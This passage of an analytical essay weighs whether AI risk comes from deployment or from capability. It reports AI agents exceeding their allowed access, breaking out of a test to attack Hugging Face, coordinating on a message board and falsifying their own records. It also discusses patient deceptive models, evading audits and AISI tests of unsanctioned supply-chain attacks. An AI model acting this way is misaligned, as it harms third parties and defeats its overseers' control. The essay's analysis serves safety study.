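Transformer also describes how an escaped model could copy itself and the company's research code to a computer the company doesn't control. The developer could then no longer stop the model by ending a test or switching off its own machines.

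American state laws do little to address harm from models before public release. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular reports. It sets no minimum standard for the reports, which stay private, and assigns a single science adviser to review them. The RAISE Act has nearly the same wording about internal use. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under any of the three laws.

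### Does risk begin with adoption?

The Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test, shows that an AI system can do harm before the public adopts it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it in Transformer to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. LeCun's comparison with airliners assumed that engineers could test a dangerous machine without putting the public at much risk, which is usually true of jet engines but wasn't true of this test.

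The incident also counts against the strict adoption-first claim, because OpenAI did not have to release the prototype to learn what its agents would do. But the laboratory testing was flawed, since OpenAI learned part of the lesson from damage to a real company and missed or misjudged several warnings along the way. A test in a better-isolated environment could have shown, without harming Hugging Face, that the agents would try to break out.

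Many security professionals see the incident as a failure of ordinary precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. OpenAI's own timeline gives this plenty of support, since staff saw unauthorised internet access in May and let a suspicious run continue in June. OpenAI accepts only part of the criticism. It considers the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

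Both explanations can be right. Better isolation would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but a human tester who escaped from a computer exercise wouldn't normally go on to steal the answers from a third party. Under either explanation, risk can begin before adoption, because a company can make security mistakes with a model that has no customers.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's revised view

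Kapoor and Narayanan had been among the best-known defenders of the view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. In their September 2026 essay, they concede that they paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

They now stand between the security professionals and the AI safety community. They agree with the security professionals that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they don't think 30-year-old security methods will be enough as agents improve. They want more investment in AI control, meaning methods that limit what an agent can do even if it misbehaves, and they expect extra money to achieve more there than in alignment. They also want companies to be legally liable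 for what their agents do.

Unlike many safety researchers, they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is bound to be catastrophic. They recommend identifying specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defending against each. In a later essay, AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they describe AI as an amplifier of existing systemic risks and reject claims that it threatens human existence.

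They also see something reassuring in the incidents. The agents' behaviour became obvious and widely known while the agents were still far from capable of serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If AI progress is continuous, people should keep getting warnings like this before anything worse happens.

The Hugging Face case only partly supports them. The harm was limited and the public reaction was strong, but early warnings help only if people act on them, and OpenAI's staff had already seen smaller ones in May and June. The agents had also started learning to falsify their own records, though they weren't yet doing it well.

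### Disabled safeguards and released products

An article in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine sceptical of claims that technology will bring catastrophe, goes further than Kapoor and Narayanan in playing down what the incidents reveal about AI. The article, written by people who say they have no special expertise in AI, attributes the Hugging Face attack to a combination of circumstances: training had rewarded cheating, the tasks were impossible, the computing budgets were almost unlimited, the test environment was poorly secured, and OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that it uses in its products. According to the article, there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

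OpenAI's measurements give some support to the argument about safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions.

If the reduction is exactly 100-fold, 1,200 unprotected agents will attempt as many such attacks, on average, as 120,000 protected ones. Internal use can therefore be dangerous even when it is much less common than public use. A developer often tests a model before adding the protections that customers will get, so the failure rate per use may be highest before release, when the model is used least. OpenAI's own measurement of the reduction used a single kind of test, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of misbehaviour.

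The Breakthrough Journal's statement about released products may therefore be right, but it doesn't show that unreleased models are safe. The model that attacked Hugging Face wasn't for sale, and this didn't reduce the harm to the company.

The authors also argue that every high-profile incident happened in a setting designed to test a model's limits. This is a fair description of ExploitGym, but the spreadsheet task in May was ordinary office work. The agent tried to get around its restrictions because some files were missing, a problem customers' agents often face. However, its attempt failed, and customers' agents normally have more safeguards.

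### Is a thousand agents a small scale?

Whether the attack counts as small-scale depends on what one counts:

| Measure of use | Amount in the July tests |
|---|---|
| Members of the public using the prototype | 0 |
| Companies running it | 1 |
| Agents launched, on all models | Tens of thousands |
| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents in the attack | About 700 |

If the 1,200 agents on the board ran for an average of 24 hours each, which is only a guess, they ran for 28,800 hours in total. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 14 years to work that many hours.

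The attack was a big operation by the standards of anyone outside a few large companies. OpenAI hasn't published the agents' computing budgets, but it says the attack came mainly from agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning. Just analysing the transcripts and messages took Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free.

The number of agents mattered because they divided up the work and passed on discoveries. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful, since the agents also got in each other's way.

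When agents can recruit each other, harm may grow much faster than the number of agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, and that 6% of all agents join once there is one. With 100 agents, the chance that a board appears is about 1%, and it would have six members. With 20,000 agents, the chance is 86%, and the board would have 1,200 members. The expected number of agents on a board is:

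- with 100 agents: 0.01 × 6 = 0.06
- with 20,000 agents: 0.86 × 1,200 ≈ 1,030

Running 200 times as many agents raises the expected number on a board about 17,000-fold.

The incident therefore shows that a system can be unsafe even without public users, but it is consistent with the broader idea that risk rises with use. If use means the number of agents or hours of work, the incident is evidence that risk can rise faster than use does.

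Releasing a model to a few people first doesn't necessarily keep its use small. Ten customers might produce something like the July attack if each runs 2,000 agents for several days, though they couldn't if each only asked a chatbot a few questions. A developer who wants to keep an early release small has to limit the number of accounts and the number of agents and computing power each customer can use.

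### What the incidents imply about catastrophe

Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents were trying to pass a test and took over other people's computers to help them do so. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that damaging Hugging Face was one of their aims.

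The lack of malice is only partly comforting, because an agent that shuts down a hospital's computers to pass a test does the same damage as a hostile one. The attack showed that agents could find and combine previously unknown weaknesses in a real company's systems, against a real security team, with no human directing them. Before July, most of the public evidence for this ability came from simulated networks.

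The incident did not show that the agents could cause a catastrophe. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid, and its defenders cut the agents off within days. Many of the agents had stopped a day earlier, when a large number of runs ended at once for reasons the investigators don't know. The agents did not contest people's ability to switch them off.

The most important unanswered question about the incident is whether the same agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope. An agent that will copy private code to pass a test might refuse to do anything that could endanger lives, and some agents did refuse to join the attack. Testers could study this safely with simulated hospitals or power companies, provided the agents didn't realise the targets were fake.

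People who worry about catastrophe mostly treat the attack as a warning. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last one we get, though this is her personal opinion and not a finding of the investigation. Nate Soares, who fears that AI systems will eventually replace humanity, also distinguishes the attack from that outcome. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," he said in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

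The limited damage so far can't settle how likely a worse outcome is. Suppose ten incidents of this kind had happened independently, none of them catastrophic. By the same 95% standard as for a clean test, the chance of catastrophe per incident could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The true chance could be far lower, and it probably was for these incidents, but ten mild incidents would be too few to show that.

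## Whether lessons carry over to more capable systems

After the Hugging Face attack, engineers closed the weaknesses, investigators studied the transcripts, and OpenAI built a new test from what had gone wrong. They could do this because people were still in control. The strongest objection to learning about safety from use is that if an AI system ever permanently took control from people, nobody could study the failure and correct the next version.

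### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the objection in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism hosted by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are not the ones they intended. They can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker systems, because people survive those systems' failures, but they can't correct a mistake after it has killed everyone.

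Yudkowsky thinks people would learn which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. With a textbook from that future, he thinks developers could probably build an aligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) in six months. He is pessimistic because developers have to find those ideas without the retries.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on lessons from weaker systems no longer applying to more capable ones. He expects this because developers have to train a system under safe conditions, while the goals it learns have to hold under dangerous ones. Some faults may not appear until a system is highly capable, and others may return after a patch seemed to remove them. For example, a highly capable system might change its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is, which a weak system couldn't do. Yudkowsky guesses that about half the alignment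 problems of superintelligence would appear only after systems had started deceiving their developers in this way.

Developers could try to produce such faults early, in a weaker system. This would be enough only if they predicted every important fault, reproduced it, and found a remedy that still worked on the stronger system. Yudkowsky also doesn't think a cautious company can avoid the problem by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one.

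### Lost space probes

"Irretrievability", which Yudkowsky posted on 4 May 2026, restates the argument with examples from engineering. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had foreseen that nobody could go and repair it, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 NASA sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, which left NASA unable to send a correction, and it never regained contact with the lander.

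Similarly, an AI company can deal with most faults by retraining or withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. But this would fail if the fault led the model to copy itself to a computer the company doesn't control.

NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry very well, but no ground test would have reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

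These examples show that engineers can have plenty of relevant experience and still get only one chance. They are weaker evidence of how often such attempts fail, because Yudkowsky chose missions that failed. Viking 1 had landed safely and worked for six years before the update that ended its mission, and the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky answers that good engineers attempt only what they understand well enough to have a real chance of achieving. He thinks AI developers understand the inner workings of their models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

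NASA also survived the loss of its probes, so its engineers could learn from Mars Observer when they designed later missions, whereas the failure Yudkowsky fears would leave no chance to try again.

### What survivable failures can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has criticized Yudkowsky, accepts part of this argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees that there will be a first critical try and that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity in an abrupt coup. But he objects that Yudkowsky often shifts from this to a different claim, that developers can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot, for instance from small models that show a particular fault.

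He also disputes the argument about deception, saying that researchers can study deceptive models before those models are dangerous. If researchers don't solve deception, the faults it hides hardly matter, because deception alone will be fatal. If they do solve it, they can trust their observations again and study the remaining faults.

Christiano also expects the abilities that systems display to give people some warning. Developers train models to do impressive work, so training should weed out a model that hides its abilities. People should therefore see a system do something slightly less impressive before any other system can build the kind of exotic weapon that Yudkowsky imagines.

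Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student and later the head of a research team at Anthropic, had privately written a similar list of disagreements. He pointed out that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. The incidents of 2026 support his point so far, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with some of their own records while they were still bad at hiding what they had done. But investigators know only about the deception they detect, so the known cases would look clumsy even if other models were deceiving people skilfully.

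Seeing a failure also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Engineers usually fix a fault because the product won't work until they do. Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. Marks disagrees, arguing that a company couldn't sell an AI system for running a power grid, for example, if the system kept doing unsafe things.

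Marks's example works for faults like blackouts, because the grid's operator would notice them and demand a repair. It doesn't work for a system that ran the grid perfectly while having goals of its own, because the operator would have no complaint.

By 2026, Yudkowsky and his critics mostly agreed that earlier failures teach something, but they still disagreed about whether the lessons would be enough. That depends on how closely the first dangerous system resembles the ones people have already studied.

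### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Yudkowsky usually describes a single system that could defeat everyone else. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined other forms a first critical try could take.

He began by observing that having only one critical try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water has one chance to avoid being poisoned, but the water is almost certainly fine.

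Carlsmith then defined a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability of AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Once AI systems have such an advantage, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguished four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | What AI agents would have to do | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent takes over without help from other agents | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any one agent |
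| Coordination | Several agents take over together | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping agents from coordinating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each case |

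The unilateral kind fits the view that catastrophic risk depends on capability, since one sufficiently powerful system could have this advantage inside a laboratory, with no customers. The other kinds require several agents, and they become more likely as people hand over more of the economy and the armed forces to AI.

Wide deployment can therefore reduce one danger while adding to another. If many companies and governments have capable agents of their own, it will be harder for a single rogue agent to overpower everyone else. Those companies and governments might use some agents to defend against an AI hacker, and others to supervise work that people can no longer follow. But AI agents would then collectively hold much of the world's power, and they could take over if they all worked together. Carlsmith suggests, among other measures, denying them the means to coordinate, such as unmonitored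 channels. That could be difficult, judging by the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July.

Agents can also cause a disaster together without communicating. A war might give many of them an opportunity at the same time, or one agent's attempt to seize power might encourage others. Agents that run on the same model may be especially likely to react in similar ways.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 agents run important services, and people can cope if no more than 20 go rogue in the same week. Each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going rogue in any week. If the agents are independent, on average one goes rogue each week, and the chance of more than 20 is practically zero. If they share a fault that sets them all off together, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each week that all 1,000 go rogue at once, or about a 5% chance over a year (1 − 0.999⁵²).

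With only 20 agents in use, people could cope even with the shared fault. Each agent is equally likely to go rogue in every case, so the danger comes from how many agents are running and from their failing together.

Carlsmith didn't estimate how likely any of the four is to end in disaster, because that depends on how hard it is to give AI systems safe motives. He warned that people might not know when the first critical try was happening, and that if they got through it, they might face another when they built a more powerful system.

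### Does the next system resemble the last?

The case for learning from use depends on AI systems becoming more useful gradually, in what OpenAI calls a continuous world, rather than in one sudden jump. OpenAI says that people who expected a sudden jump considered the release of ChatGPT bad for safety, while people who expected gradual progress considered it a chance to learn.

OpenAI favours the continuous view but doesn't fully rely on it. It describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and is cautious about assuming that current training methods will produce aligned systems by default.

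Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require the drastic shift from low to high intelligence that Yudkowsky describes. He argues that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so their methods only have to carry over from each stage to the next.

This is a good reason to doubt that developers will have to make one enormous leap. However, a gradual improvement in ability can still suddenly change what a system gets done, as it did on the simulated network Zero Energy.

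Gradual progress can also be too fast to learn from. In "Irretrievability", Yudkowsky gives the example of the German invasion of France in 1940. German units crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its fortifications between the first and the second. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it needed six months to understand and correct a failure but released a more capable model every three months. Two more models would be out before it could apply the lesson from the first.

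Even if each step is small, the risks can add up. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses a proposal to accept continued AI development if its chance of causing human extinction is below 2%. He warns against applying that limit separately to each release. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance that at least one of 35 releases would do so is:

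1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

Real releases wouldn't be independent. If the first 20 models were safe because of a sound training method, the 21st would probably be safe for the same reason, so the total risk would be lower than this sum. The sum is still a useful warning to anyone who judges each model only by how little it differs from the last.

The evidence on whether lessons carry over is mixed, and it comes from systems that couldn't have defeated humanity. OpenAI's forecasts from one GPT-5 model to the next were usually close, so common kinds of misbehaviour seem fairly predictable between similar models. But an OpenAI model that could work for very long periods behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Neither result shows what would happen when a system first became able to take control.

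### What a clean record leaves out

The rule of three gives an upper bound after a clean record, but that bound applies to future use only if the model, its uses and its incentives stay the same. An update changes the model, and a customer can change its uses by connecting it to a bank account. Its incentives change when misbehaviour becomes advantageous, which can happen without an update, for example if the developer switches off a monitor.

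Yudkowsky compares drawing lessons from weaker systems about more capable ones to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by seeing how they handle ten dollars. A patient thief would return the ten dollars, as an honest person would.

Suppose a developer thinks a new system has an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of being clumsily dangerous, and a 5% chance of being patiently dangerous. A patient system behaves well until it has a good chance of succeeding. The developer watches the system for a year, during which it never gets such a chance, and sees nothing wrong. A clumsy system would almost certainly have given itself away by then, so two possibilities remain:

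- safe: 80 / (80 + 5) ≈ 94%
- patiently dangerous: 5 / (80 + 5) ≈ 6%

The developer is right to be reassured, because the total chance of danger has fallen from 20% to 6%. But the chance that the system is dangerous and patient has risen slightly, from 5% to 6%. Another ten years without a real opportunity wouldn't reduce that chance, because a safe system and a patient, dangerous one would leave the same record.

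Christiano argues that training weeds out models that hide their abilities. A patient system could still get through training by doing excellent work while hiding its intentions. Christiano agrees that, beyond some level of capability, systems with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence.

Testers can try to tell the two apart by giving the system fake opportunities to misbehave. If a patient system fell for each fake half the time, testers would have a 99.9% chance of catching it with ten independent fakes (1 − 0.5¹⁰). But the fakes may share a flaw that lets the system recognise all of them, which is one reason evaluation awareness matters.

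Häggström considers today's tests circular because their results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive the testers, which is part of what developers need to find out. He also thinks AI has not yet caused a society-wide disaster mostly because the models' abilities are limited. He is right that past safety is weak evidence about a system with new opportunities, but the tests still have some use. A model that fails a hacking test may have done so on purpose, but if it breaks into a server and the testers confirm this by checking the server themselves, they know it has that ability. Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, although they can't yet interpret most of it.

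### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that if small failures teach useful lessons and large ones may be fatal, preventing the small ones could be a mistake. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her.

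Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

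Cappelen and colleagues present a philosophical puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the very implausible conclusion that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. They consider several ways to avoid that conclusion.

An optimist would deny the first premise and hope that safety measures prevent the failure altogether. But suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. Measures that prevented the early failure would reduce expected deaths only if they had more than a 99% chance of preventing the later one too.

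Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that reliable, because every measure depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also requires ever greater precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Developers might use AI to improve safety as fast as it increases the danger, but the balance would fluctuate, and disaster could occur during even a brief period when safety fell behind.

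Another option is to accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage. The philosophers see value in ordinary precautions such as developing antiviral drugs, but they warn that mitigation could make the timing of failures more variable. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 5 then does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 1 or year 9, the average date is still year 5, but the average damage is 41 units ((1 + 81) / 2).

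Critics could also object to judging safety measures by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village means the first successful attack will be much bigger, but anyone who can save it obviously should. They reply that later AI disasters, unlike the terrorist's later attacks, are not certain, and that an early disaster might make later ones less likely.

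Their argument is weakest here. A climber who breaks a leg at four feet stops climbing, but an early AI disaster would help only if it made people stop, slow down or take more care. Otherwise people would suffer both the early disaster and the later one. Yet the philosophers doubt that people could apply lessons fast enough to keep up with AI. In a footnote, they call it somewhat naive to expect that a severe failure would end all climbing forever, though they admit they have no conclusive argument against this. If a severe failure wouldn't stop people, a milder one seems even less likely to. OpenAI, for example, resumed its cyber tests within days of discovering that its agents had taken control of an internal service.

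They also concede that some safety measures are more like handles fixed to the rock than like chalk. Handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips, so she may be better off with them even though she climbs higher. Many AI safety measures are like handles. Isolating an agent from outside networks, for instance, makes an accident less likely and limits the damage if one happens.

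The argument is more convincing for measures that mainly make a system look safe, such as a patch that removes a warning sign but leaves its cause in place. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which could speed up the creation of a dangerous system.

### Trial and error with bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on Anthropic's research blog, proposes a way to learn from mistakes without letting them become disasters. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The author, who works at Anthropic and describes the opinions as personal, doubts that anybody will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a training method will work. The author therefore recommends that developers concentrate on detecting misaligned models and trying again.

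Under this plan, a developer trains a model in the usual way and audits it several times during training. The audits use many largely independent methods, such as examining the model's internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If there is a warning sign in any of them, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes something and tries again. Once a model passes, the developer begins to release it inside and outside the company, and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning appears at that stage, the developer goes back to look for the cause.

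Anthropic did a limited version of this with its model Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found signs that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and partly corrected this by adjusting the training.

The plan assumes that the process will end after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model which passes is then very likely to be aligned. The essay gives reasons why either assumption could fail. One is that repeated attempts can select for a model that evades the audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audits together miss 1 in 1,000 misaligned models and always pass an aligned one:

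| Share of training attempts that produce an aligned model | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the model which passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 500 | 50% |

The audits are equally good in both cases, but passing them is much weaker evidence of alignment when aligned models are rare. A developer who needed hundreds of attempts should therefore distrust the model that finally passed. The essay suggests that a developer with excellent audits might safely repeat the process thousands of times, but those audits would have to miss far fewer than 1 in 1,000 misaligned models.

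Such a low rate is achievable only if the methods make different mistakes. Six methods that each miss 30% of misaligned models would together miss about 1 in 1,400 (0.3⁶) if their mistakes were independent, but could miss as many as 30% if they all missed the same ones. To look for shared weaknesses, the essay recommends that researchers deliberately build misaligned models designed to pass every audit. If they succeed, the audits need improvement, but failure is only modest evidence of safety, because the researchers may not have thought of the kind of misaligned model that training would produce.

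The warning signs may also be ambiguous, since a harmful action can be an honest mistake. Developers then have to decide how worried to be, and the essay acknowledges that competition will influence their decision. It adds that alignment might be very slow and expensive, in which case the plan works only if competitors and regulators give developers enough time.

In 2025, the author considered the record encouraging because it contained essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing before release. The incidents of 2026 don't plainly refute this, since better tests might have caught the behaviour, but they show that thorough testing is harder than it sounds. Written reasoning, one of the proposed sources of evidence, has also become less useful, since Astra's is less likely than its predecessors' to reveal misbehaviour.

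The essay's most important limit is that its plan covers only early systems that are about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Systems that reason substantially better than people could be harder to align with existing methods, and might get around the audits in ways no human tester would think of. The essay therefore offers no answer to Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence, except that human-level systems might help researchers find one.

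Christiano thinks AI could speed up this research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with one. But the developer would have to trust the systems doing the work. A misaligned system that had passed every audit could sabotage the methods people were relying on to align its successor.

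## Telling the effect of use from the effect of capability

Incidents should increase as more people use AI if harm comes mainly from use, or as models improve if capability matters more. Use and capability have risen together, so an increase in incidents would fit either explanation.

The table pairs ChatGPT's weekly users, from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), with the best score any model had reached by then on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the index by combining many tests of AI models into a single scale.

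| Date | ChatGPT weekly users | Best index score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | 126.2 |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | 300 million | 142.7 |
| March 2025 | 500 million | 144.6 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 150.3 |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | 156.2 |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion | 162.5 |

The correlation between the index and the logarithm of weekly users is about 0.96 across these dates and three others in the same period, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Both have kept rising. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn, and Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists the best score as 174.

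Neither column measures exactly what the argument is about. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only the differences between scores mean anything. A specialised model can also score low and still be very good at hacking.

The number of weekly users is a poor measure of how often a system is used. In August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on text messages for free accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, so the number of messages could have jumped without any new users. Other companies' figures don't help much either. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google and Meta count monthly users, which can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly users.

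### A model with two causes

A simple statistical model gives use and capability separate effects:

log(incidents) = a + b × log(uses) + c × capability

The coefficient b measures how fast incidents grow with use. If b is 1, ten times the use brings ten times the incidents, and if b is 2, it brings a hundred times as many. With base-10 logarithms, each extra point of capability multiplies incidents by 10ᶜ when use stays the same. The constant a sets the overall level of incidents.

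Strict proportionality means b = 1 and c = 0, so use alone explains the number of incidents. In a looser version, b = 1 but c is not zero. Doubling the use of any one model would then double its harm, but some models would do more harm per use than others.

The positions in this debate don't come with numbers attached, but they translate roughly as follows:

| Position | Minor harms, such as bad advice | Severe harms, such as a long power cut |
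|---|---|---|
| Strict proportionality | b = 1, c = 0 | b = 1, c = 0 |
| Risk comes mainly from deployment | b near 1, c near zero or negative because better models make fewer mistakes | b near 1, c small |
| Catastrophic risk depends on capability | Much the same | c large, probably with a sudden jump |

The last two positions can agree about minor harms. They can even agree that b is near 1 for severe harms, because in the threshold model risk is roughly proportional to use once a model has the dangerous ability. Their disagreement is about c for severe harms. (A sudden jump would need an extra term, since the equation only allows a steady increase.)

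No value of b or c would settle the adoption-first claim, which is about what people can find out in advance.

### One record, two explanations

Suppose, with invented numbers, that use and capability rise together for three years:

| Year | Uses | Capability | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 130 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 million | 140 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 million | 150 | 1,000 |

Strict proportionality (a = −5, b = 1, c = 0) fits perfectly, and so does the theory that use has no effect (a = −12, b = 0, c = 0.1). Any mixture with b + 10c = 1 fits just as well, and ten more years of the same pattern wouldn't help to choose between them.

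The choice of explanation matters once use and capability stop rising together. Suppose that in year 4 the developer builds a model with a capability of 160 but, as a precaution, limits it to 1 million uses. The first explanation predicts 10 incidents and the second predicts 10,000. An even mixture, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.05, predicts about 316.

Use and capability aren't perfectly correlated in the real figures, so a statistician could in principle separate their effects. But their correlation is 0.96, which makes the margin of error on b and c more than three times as wide as it would be if they were unrelated, and the data cover only ten dates. Other things also grew over the same years, such as the tools that agents can reach and the hours they work unsupervised.

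Capability also increases use. Help Net Security reports that the median successful attack on the simulated network Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Somebody with $10,000 could pay for about 23 attempts with the older model or 59 with the newer one. The equation would count the extra attempts as an effect of use, although they became affordable because the model improved. Even a perfect estimate of c would leave out that part of capability's effect.

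### Changing the model and keeping the tasks

Researchers can avoid most of this by giving different models the same tasks about the same number of times. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026) reports such a test by AISI. The researchers placed OpenAI's models in simulated hacking contests whose instructions listed the networks the models could attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers counted how often a model, without being asked, tried to reach its target by slipping malicious code into an outside open-source project.

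Astra went that far in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times. Even if the five runs of a scenario count as one observation, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol.

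The number of users can't explain it either, so this is evidence against the strict claim that c = 0. But the test shows that the model matters without isolating the effect of capability, because Astra and Sol also differ in their training and in how readily they suspect a simulation.

The rates apply to unusual conditions. AISI had written the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and switched off the classifiers, the separate software meant to block such attacks. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Ten of the scenarios were the ones in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. This biases the results against Astra, but leaving those scenarios out would lower its rate only to about 27%. Some runs ended while the model was still trying, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

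In those ten scenarios, Souly and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra's attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. This sixfold reduction is larger than the difference between Astra and Sol across all the scenarios, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that context matters a great deal. Astra had also asked its operator for permission in 82% of runs in these scenarios, but it received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, whereas a person might have refused.

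Its suspicion that the targets were fake may have encouraged some of the attacks. The researchers still count the attacks as a failure to follow instructions, because the outside projects were off limits whether or not they were real.

### More models, and a less tidy pattern

Two months later AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for eight models on the same kind of test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did not try in any run.

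The attack rate doesn't always rise with capability. Opus 5 scores higher than Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index (161.6 compared with 157.7) but attacked much less often. One explanation is that Anthropic improved its newer models' alignment, and another is that those models recognised what the test was for. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

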